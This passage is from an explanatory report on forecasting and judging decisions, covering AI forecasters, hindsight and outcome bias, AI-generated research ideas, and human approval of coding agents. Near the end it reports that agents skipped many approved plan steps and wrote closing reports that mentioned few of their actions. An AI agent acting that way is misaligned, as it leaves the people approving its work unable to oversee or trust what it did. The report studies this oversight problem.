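Here do(X) means that someone imposes X regardless of severity. The second formula is correct only if z includes everything that affects both the decision and the outcome.

One remedy is to ask about mild and severe epidemics separately. People can't do this for many factors, since ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that an AI forecaster could answer all of them for a little more money, and reports that at least one company tries something similar, although nobody has studied how well it works. This method would still fail if the forecaster left out an important factor. The other remedy is to decide some cases at random, so that severity can't influence the decision and the two formulas give the same answer.

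### AI forecasters

The best AI systems are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters at answering ordinary questions about what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The benchmark combines questions from statistical series with questions from betting and forecasting sites.

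The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those people worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are a large part of what makes them good. It also says the AI systems may be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that comparing an AI with a human crowd is circular if the AI can look up the crowd's answer.

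The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in the site's open summer competition on 20 August.

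None of this tests whether AI systems can predict the effect of an action. Alexander, who spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier and found the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026 the experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

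The institute has also revived the idea behind FOCUS, and Karger, the former FOCUS forecaster, is one of the researchers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described a first version in June, built on Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. The researchers copied saved games, gave one civilisation 500 extra gold or a new form of government, and played on. Ten people tried the benchmark, but only on questions without such changes, and they did about as well as someone who gives every answer the same probability.

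A larger version followed in November. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and replayed each one from there 1,000 times with different random events. If something happened in 300 of the replays, its true probability was about 30%. The researchers could therefore score a forecast f against the true probability q, as (f − q)², instead of against a single outcome that depended partly on luck. They asked 24 AI models for forecasts, revealed one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again.

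When the new fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.119, which corresponds to a typical error of about 34 percentage points. Ignoring the new fact and repeating the base rate from other games would have scored 0.064, and no model beat that.

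Accounting for the new fact was only a small part of the difficulty. A forecaster who ignored it but knew the true probability without it would have scored 0.015. Most of the models' error was therefore already in their first forecasts, because they lacked the knowledge of the game needed to predict what would normally happen. The revealed facts were also events that happened on their own in some of the replays, so this part of the benchmark tests conditional forecasts, not forecasts of effects.

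A simulated epidemic tested how well models predict the effect of a vaccine. The models read a report of an outbreak among 5,000 people and predicted how many more would catch the disease if none, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models that answered every vaccine question beat a crude forecast that ignored the vaccine, but that forecast was easy to beat because the prompt included the vaccine's 95% reduction in the risk of infection per exposure. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models did better than textbook epidemic equations that used the same report. The more capable models generally did better on both tasks.

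These results probably understate what AI can do, because the researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and the report left out much of the information in the simulation. However, the equations used the same incomplete report, so missing information can't fully explain the results. No people answered the vaccine questions.

AI has done better at predicting experiments on people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, now an old model, to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which at least matched the accuracy of human forecasters. Most of these experiments measured how a text changed people's stated opinions, which is closer to a language model's training data than gym visits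 or epidemics are.

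## How the same decisions are judged once the result is known

People who know the result of a decision struggle to judge it as it looked beforehand. So although people often predict badly, letting actions go ahead and judging them by what happens is also unreliable.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know a result, to think it was more predictable than it was. For example, after a database migration with a 5% risk of failure fails, a manager might say that anyone could have seen it coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the decider could not have known what the result would be. The manager would show this bias by accepting the 5% figure but thinking less of the engineer who approved the migration because it failed.

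### How predictable the result seemed

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible endings. One group read only this. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one ending as true, a different ending for each group, so most of these groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending.

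Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the reported ending seemed more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also affected how relevant students found the evidence. The detail that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed more relevant to students told of a British victory than to those told of a Gurkha victory.

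This doesn't yet prove a bias, because a result can be real evidence. Someone who knows little about the Gurkhas may reasonably conclude from their victory that they were stronger than the account suggested. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. If they could do this, their answers would match those of the uninformed students on average, but their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not seen the ending, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

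People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people in a study that Fischhoff describes estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025). Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12, but the reported confidence interval (0.07 to 0.37) is not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers may be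 a misprint. The FORRT replication database's page for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one other attempt, by Pinto in 2024, which also failed. The title of Pinto's study is very similar to that of the Brazilian study, so the two may share data.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain for short accounts of events that readers care little about. However, Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias has since turned up in many other experiments and also outside the laboratory.

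### How good the decision seemed

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether a decision's result affects how people judge it even when they know the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead. If we count only years of life, the patient can expect 10 more without the operation and about 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 with it. This calculation is the same whether or not he dies from the operation.

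Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They saw both versions of the heart case, placed far apart in the list. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so they could not remember and repeat an earlier rating.

| Who decided, and what happened | 20 students, 1988 | 692 people, 2023 |
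|---|---|---|
| Doctor, operation succeeds | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Doctor, operation fails | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient, operation succeeds | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient, operation fails | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the newer study, the differences were 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor decided and 0.77 when the patient did, both large effects for psychology.

Whether people show a bias depends partly on what they think a good decision is. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the result ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still gave higher ratings after successes. In the newer study, most people thought the result should count, so they were following their own standard, which differs from that of decision theorists. The 44 who said it should not count also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96), but the group is small, so the evidence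 is weak.

A death might also suggest that the doctor had overlooked something. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the doctor had no relevant information beyond what the students had read, and did not personally perform the operation. The operation's outcome still shifted ratings by 2.9 points on a 60-point scale, a much smaller effect, though these students saw both versions of each case.

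Gambles on a roulette wheel can't involve hidden information. In one such gamble, a man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In some cases, students also learned what the rejected option would have paid, which approvers rarely find out. They rated the decision to take the safe $200 at 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing, but at 9.3 when told it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option moved ratings by 5.0 points on average, about half as much as the result of a gamble the person took. Even if a company could find out what a rejected migration would have done, the engineer who rejected it would probably get some credit or blame for luck.

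### Doctors, jurors and judges

Knowing the outcome also affects how professionals judge decisions. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study, and each saw only one version of a case.

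Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Changes this large hardly seem justified, even if reviewers reasonably suspected that a permanent injury pointed to some failing the summary left out. Reviewers with that suspicion could also have answered that the care was impossible to judge.

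A second opinion may not reveal the problem. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) summarises a talk by Cheney about pairs of reviewers who read the same files independently. They agreed only slightly about care that had led to temporary injuries, and fairly well about care that had led to permanent ones. The better agreement may reflect a shared tendency to find fault when the harm is severe. The Pittsburgh experts who estimated comatose patients' chances could also have shared an error, since they knew the patients had died.

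Courts face the problem whenever they decide whether someone was negligent. A common American rule compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would prevent, L, multiplied by the probability of that harm, P. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) based an experiment on this rule. In the scenario, a city has a new drawbridge, and debris caught under it in winter could flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

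The researchers played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. Some acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. Of the committee members, 24% wanted to hire the operator, but 58% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring the operator. In a third group, jurors whom the judge had warned about hindsight, 56% held the city liable.

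With about 25 people in each group, the true gap between committee members and jurors could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 55 points. The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. A trial encourages people to assign blame, and some jurors may have wanted the bakery to get its money. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that jurors also gave higher probabilities of a flood. But the estimates hardly differed between the groups among people who reached the same verdict, so some jurors may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match. The cause makes little difference to the city, since most committee members thought the precaution unnecessary before the flood and most jurors thought afterwards that the city should have taken it.

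Professional judges have more practice at setting aside what they know, but Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich concluded in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) that they too are prone to common errors of judgement. They used a short questionnaire to test 167 US federal magistrate judges for five such errors, including hindsight bias. They discuss the study further in *Judging by Heuristic* (2002).

### A reasonable decision and a good result

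The city's decision not to hire the drawbridge operator turned out badly, because it saved $100,000 and a flood did $1 million of damage. Whether the decision was reasonable given what the city knew at the time is a separate question, but knowing about the flood tends to distort people's answers to it.

The flood also matters for what the city should do next. Suppose its engineers had thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 4% or 14%. The average is 9%, which is below the 10% threshold, so it was reasonable not to hire anyone. A flood in the first winter is 3.5 times as likely if the risk is 14%, so the engineers should now put more weight on that figure, and their estimate rises to

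$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.04 + 0.14 \times 0.14}{0.04 + 0.14} \approx 0.12$$

The city should therefore hire an operator for the second winter, although it made no mistake in the first. A juror may correctly conclude from the flood that an operator is worth the money and still be wrong to call the city negligent.

A result can also be fair evidence about whether the decision was reasonable. If nobody recorded what an engineer checked before a migration, a failure makes it more likely that the engineer skipped something. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats results as a distinct category of evidence about earlier risks and the quality of decisions, and criticises courts for handling such evidence inconsistently. Baron and Hershey also accept this use of results, so they told their students everything the decider knew. The more complete the record of what the decider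 knew, the less the result should change anyone's opinion of the decision.

People don't seem to make that adjustment well. *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* describes experiments about a dam manager who holds back excess water. The researchers varied the chance of rain, so that holding the water was either right or wrong given the odds, and separately varied whether heavy rain fell. They found strong evidence of outcome bias.

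### How much one result can tell

Suppose rehearsing a migration cuts the risk of losing data from 10% to 1%, and an engineer in a hurry skips the rehearsal. Nine times out of ten, nothing goes wrong and the engineer saves a day's work. Despite that good result, skipping the rehearsal was a bad decision if losing the data would be much worse than losing a day's work.

Now suppose a manager sees only the result and initially thinks it equally likely that the engineer rehearsed or not. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a result r:

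$$\frac{P(\text{skipped} \mid r)}{P(\text{rehearsed} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{skipped})}{P(\text{rehearsed})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{skipped})}{P(r \mid \text{rehearsed})}$$

If the migration works, the last fraction is 0.90/0.99, and the probability that the engineer skipped the rehearsal falls only from 50% to 48%. Bringing it below 20% would take 15 successful migrations in a row, all done the same way. If the data are lost, the fraction is 0.10/0.01, and the probability rises to 91%.

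When a practice usually ends well, people can therefore learn very little about it from one success. They can learn a lot from one failure, but only if failures are much more common after bad decisions than after good ones. When everybody already knows the odds, as with the bypass operation, a death is no evidence about the quality of the decision. Anyone who rewards people for single results will also reward the skipped rehearsal nine times out of ten. The same problem arises when developers train an AI system on observed results.

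Baron and Hershey tested whether people notice the information in a single result. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One was an ordinary deck with 26 red and 26 black cards. The other was a "mystery deck" whose mix nobody knew. In one condition, the other student first chose the mystery deck, drew a card and put it back, and then switched to the ordinary deck.

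A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with that deck, because if every mix was equally likely at first, the chance of another red card is now about two-thirds. A black card is a reason to leave. The student who won and then switched therefore made a slight mistake, and the student who lost and then switched was right. But the first student won again with the ordinary deck and the second lost again, and participants seem to have judged them by those results. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

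People also overreact to single results in their own work. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss even when the margin was too narrow to be informative.

### Warnings and other remedies

Telling people to ignore the result has done almost nothing. Fischhoff's instruction reduced the effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could easily be chance, and the judge's warning in the flood trial changed the share of jurors who found the city liable by less than two points. In earlier attempts reviewed by Kamin and Rachlinski, urging people to try harder, making the task more personal, paying for unbiased answers and explaining the bias all failed. Half a century after his first experiments, Fischhoff still reports that warnings have no discernible effect.

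Making people argue for another result works somewhat better. In the studies that Kamin and Rachlinski count as partial successes, participants had to give reasons the result might have been different or list facts that supported other outcomes. The jurors in the flood study were only asked to imagine alternatives, and may not have done so. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing people's attention to the decider's intentions before they gave their ratings reduced outcome bias.

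The surest remedy is to hide the result from the people who judge the decision. Legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide about negligence before they learn what happened. Jurors would still guess that an accident had happened, since otherwise nobody would have sued. A hospital or a software company could avoid this problem by mixing cases that went wrong with similar ones that went well, and showing reviewers only what the decision-maker knew at the time.

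Writing down a risk estimate before acting takes little effort. If the engineer recorded a one-in-twenty risk on Friday, nobody has to reconstruct it on Monday after the data have been lost. The record should reduce hindsight bias, since people misremember even their own forecasts. It would do less about outcome bias, because the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments knew the exact odds and still gave lower ratings to the gambles that lost.

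## Researchers rating ideas before and after they are carried out

Ratings that people write down before a project starts are safe from hindsight bias, but research groups usually pursue the ideas they rate highest, so nobody learns whether the others would have worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by choosing at random which ideas researchers carried out. One panel rated the written ideas and another rated the finished projects. Neither panel knew which ideas came from people and which from an AI.

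### 43 ideas and 100 hours of work on each

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same group. Experts in natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language, wrote some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the rest. Each idea proposed a new prompting technique, a way of instructing a language model, for instance to make it less biased or better at admitting uncertainty. The ideas had to be feasible within three months.

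For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could choose their preferred topics but were assigned their ideas at random. They spent 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

The researchers could change details such as the test data or the exact wording of prompts, but not the proposed method. Si and colleagues checked every change and counted about three per project for both AI and human ideas. They dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. Reviewers compared each paper with an outline of the original idea and rated faithfulness at 6.4 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.5 for human ones. They gave the code the same average score in both groups. Careless work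 on the AI ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on them.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

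Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each idea was counted once. When each review was counted separately, the human lead was significant on everything except novelty. This is weaker evidence, because several reviews of one project still concern only one idea.

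The AI ideas also fell significantly further than the human ideas on every score. For effectiveness, the difference between the two falls can be split into two parts:

$$(6.00-4.13)-(4.83-4.78)=(6.00-4.83)+(4.78-4.13)=1.82$$

About two-thirds of the difference comes from the AI ideas' early lead, which disappeared. The rest comes from the human ideas' later lead, which could be due to chance. The first panel was therefore wrong to expect the AI ideas to work better, but it is much less certain that the human ideas were better.

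### How well early scores predicted later ones

The human ideas kept almost the same average score for effectiveness, but the first panel could not tell which of them would succeed. In an appendix, the correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the ideas were carried out is 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlations were 0.21 and −0.32, so the AI ideas that most excited the first panel tended to excite the second slightly less.

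With so few ideas, these correlations are very uncertain. For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.25 to 0.54. Averaging the two groups narrows the range to about −0.2 to 0.4. Reviewers' individual tastes also add noise to both the before and after scores, which weakens the correlation, much as chance did in the gym megastudy. If half of the variation in each set of scores is noise, even a panel with perfect foresight would have an expected correlation of only 0.5. The results therefore count against strong foresight but are compatible with moderate foresight.

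### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Many reviewers in the first panel assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The second panel could see whether the experiments had succeeded. Its reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, and questioned whether a method would work elsewhere. The first panel had almost entirely overlooked most of these problems.

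Some proposals included attractive steps that never happened. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another, for adapting a model's answers to different cultures, included having native speakers rate the answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished project complained about the lack of human ratings. Six of the 24 AI ideas, and none of the human ones, lost their planned human ratings in this way. Leaving out those six hardly changes the results, so the missing ratings explain little of why the AI ideas' scores fell more.

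The later scores do not measure the quality of the idea alone, because a missing comparison may be the fault of whoever ran the experiment. Similarly, if an engineer carries out a colleague's migration plan and it fails, the plan may have been bad, or the engineer may have skipped a check that the plan's author took for granted.

### Other explanations for the fall

The second panel may have been harsher than the first, and finished papers may face stricter standards than proposals. Either would lower both groups' scores, and the overall score of the human ideas did fall by 0.6 points. But an equal reduction in both groups' scores would not change the difference between their falls. Stricter standards could lower the AI ideas' scores more if those ideas had more hidden faults, but then the first panel would still have overrated them by missing those faults.

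The researchers chose at random which ideas to carry out. If they had carried out only the top-rated ones, the obvious explanation for the falls in score would be regression to the mean, the tendency of scores that are extreme partly by luck to move towards the average when measured again. The random draw could still have picked AI ideas that happened to have generous early reviewers. The significance test accounts for this kind of luck, because noise in the early scores also makes the falls vary more from idea to idea.

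Outcome bias is harder to dismiss. An idea is equally original whether or not it works, yet the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty. Disappointing results may have made them seem less original, much as a patient's death makes a doctor's decision seem worse. Changes in novelty scores also correlated at 0.81 with changes in overall scores. But the second panel may instead have seen from the finished work how ordinary some methods were. Outcome bias is less of a problem for the effectiveness score, since reviewers were supposed to base it on the results.

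The study tested an older model, which limits how far its results apply to AI today. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts at planning experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI wrote the code. It measured how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. OpenAI's o1 dates from about the same period as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best human attempts would have needed only about 7% of its computing time to match its score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4.

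AI ideas are therefore probably much better now than they were in the study by Si and colleagues. But the planners in *TasteVal* saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so the benchmark doesn't test how accurately people rate a finished proposal. Better proposals could also earn higher ratings and still be overrated.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

A rating from 1 to 10 can mean different things to different reviewers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead asked which of two methods did better on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that a published paper had used to compare them, so each question had a definite answer. They removed the results from the descriptions and put 45 pairs to 25 experts in language processing, with five experts for each of five topics. The experts spent about nine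 minutes on each answer.

| Who chose | 45 pairs | All 1,585 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | – |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 64.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | – | 51.9% |

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about as good as tossing a coin. The best experts' score is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The experts also had little shared opinion to pool, since an expert's answer agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

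Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs in this test challenging, and their own system did worse on them than on the full set. With only 45 pairs, a panel that is right 60% of the time in the long run would still get 22 or fewer right about one time in eleven. The trained system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, which could also be partly luck. Its score on the full set is much more reliable, but no people tried that set.

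The untrained models' score of 52% may reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. Each model saw every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The experts judged each pair only once.

The researchers also tested the trained system on 33 pairs from the projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned. Each pair consisted of a new idea and the existing method it was meant to beat. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

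### Newer models and another comparison with experts

A much smaller model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public rankings. It chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without this training, under the same strict scoring. A version trained to explain its choices got 67% on the test set that Wen and colleagues built. But none of the trained versions got more than 49% on pairs from outside language processing, where GPT-5 got 46%, so much of what the model learned seems to apply only to language processing.

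The latest models do fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to existing programs, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 ideas, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in the results. Kimi K3, the weakest model, predicted the direction correctly for 69% of the ideas, and its predictions explained 13% of the variation. The models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for others'. The task was probably easier than judging sincere proposals, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse.

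Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate the size of changes. When a change improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had on average predicted about 1.2. An approver has to reason the other way, from the prediction to the likely result. The product of the two regression slopes is R², the share of variation explained, so

$$\text{actual change per unit predicted}=\frac{R^2}{\text{predicted change per unit actual}}=\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx 0.8$$

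If Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement is about 0.8 units on average. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models. Anyone using these predictions to choose ideas should expect smaller effects than predicted.

No people made predictions in that study. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested only models, asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the researchers' own tasks. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation.

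For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. They tested both models and human experts, who answered questions in their own specialities. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models, the leading ones of late 2025 and older, were right between 14% and 26% of the time. Many questions required a number or a written answer, so guessing would usually fail.

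The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time in both cases. An approver who could judge this as well as the experts could decide on the predictable plans and ask for a small trial of the others. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that people also did better than an older model, GPT-4o, when both used the same evidence to judge whether and when 100 advances in AI research would happen.

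### Whether AI proposals are harder to judge

The study by Si and colleagues is good evidence that people overrate AI proposals on average, for one model's ideas about prompting in 2024. It provides no real evidence that people are worse at telling good proposals from bad ones when the proposals come from AI rather than humans. Early scores predicted later effectiveness slightly better for AI ideas than for human ideas. They predicted later excitement better for human ideas, and although that gap was larger, it could easily be chance.

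Both problems have a plausible explanation. A person who writes a detailed, fluent proposal has usually thought about it for some time, so reviewers can treat good writing as a sign of a sound plan. But a language model can write just as fluently about a plan that won't work. It can also promise that native speakers will rate the results without having to arrange this, while a researcher may have to find and pay the raters.

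Reviewers no longer seem to prefer AI proposals, though. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 AI proposals and 96 research papers from 2026 without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 50 for expected success and the papers 71, while the gap for presentation was only four points. The reviewers were not simply rewarding good writing, since proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on presentation and soundness but lower on expected success.

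This comparison disadvantages the AI. The human work was finished papers, whose authors had probably dropped many ideas that failed, and most of the AI models were small. Reviewers also labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, compared with 39% for the papers, and may have scored the proposals lower for that reason. However, nobody carried out the proposals, and if only 30% of them would have succeeded, even a score of 50 might be too high.

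To settle the question, researchers would need to mix human proposals with proposals from current models and have people state the probability that each would beat a named method by a set margin. The researchers would then have to carry out all the proposals or a random sample. If people gave the AI proposals an average probability of 60% but only 40% succeeded, while their forecasts for human proposals were about right, they would be overrating the AI proposals. A lower AUROC for AI proposals than for human ones would show that people are worse at telling which AI proposals will succeed.

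Detecting the second result would take a large study. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.4 for human ideas from one of 0.2 for AI ideas, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 325 ideas of each kind. At 100 hours each, that is 65,000 hours of work. AI agents could do it more cheaply if the experiments were small. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 short experiments, forecast the result of each and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and all but three produced a result.

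The models' forecasts in that study were better than the base rate. But the AI auditors who judged the results did not find the models' top choices clearly more valuable than the experiments they had written down first. Adding human proposals and human forecasters to this design would provide most of what is missing, but using AI forecasters alone would not. Kanke cites research in which language models were strongly biased towards approving proposals.

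Someone other than the proposer should also decide what counts as success. Kanke let each model set its own threshold, and two of OpenAI's models usually chose a stricter statistical test than the others. Those two models' sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for two of Anthropic's models. In one case, four experiments supported the same hypothesis, but one counted as a failure because its threshold was eight percentage points instead of five.

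## People approving the plans and commands of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Someone who supervises an agent may have to judge hundreds of proposed actions in a day, often within seconds, while reviewers of research ideas usually have time to think about each one. Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents first came into heavy use.

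### What the approver sees

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask a person to approve a whole plan or a single command. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how plan approval works. The agent first reads the relevant files and traces how the parts of the program fit together. It then writes a plan that lists the files it intends to change and describes the changes. The user can approve the plan or ask for revisions, and some tools also let the user edit it. The agent changes the code only after the user approves the plan.

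An agent that needs permission to run a command stops in the middle of its work, displays the command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that some tools also let the user grant permission for the rest of the session.

An AI agent migrating a database might ask a person to approve a plan, such as "back up the orders, convert the dates, load everything into the new database, compare the totals", or a command, such as "make migrate". The plan explains the purpose but leaves out details, so a person who approves it can't catch a mistake in the exact settings of a later command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. The command is exact, but its effects depend on code that the approver doesn't see. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your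 Files*, 2026). Of the 290 reports that paper examines, 31 involved prompts that showed commands but not their effects on files, and another 80 involved users who had turned the prompts off.

The agent may also depart from the plan after the user approves it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with activity logs in 2,646 real coding sessions and found that, on average, agents never carried out 28% of the planned steps. The measure is coarse, because it sorts all steps into six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. Departing from a plan can be sensible, and users were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had strayed further from its plan. But when an agent did depart from its plan, whoever approved the plan had judged something other than what the agent did. The agents' closing reports don't make up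 for this, because they mentioned only about one action in eleven.

### Editing plans before an agent carries them out

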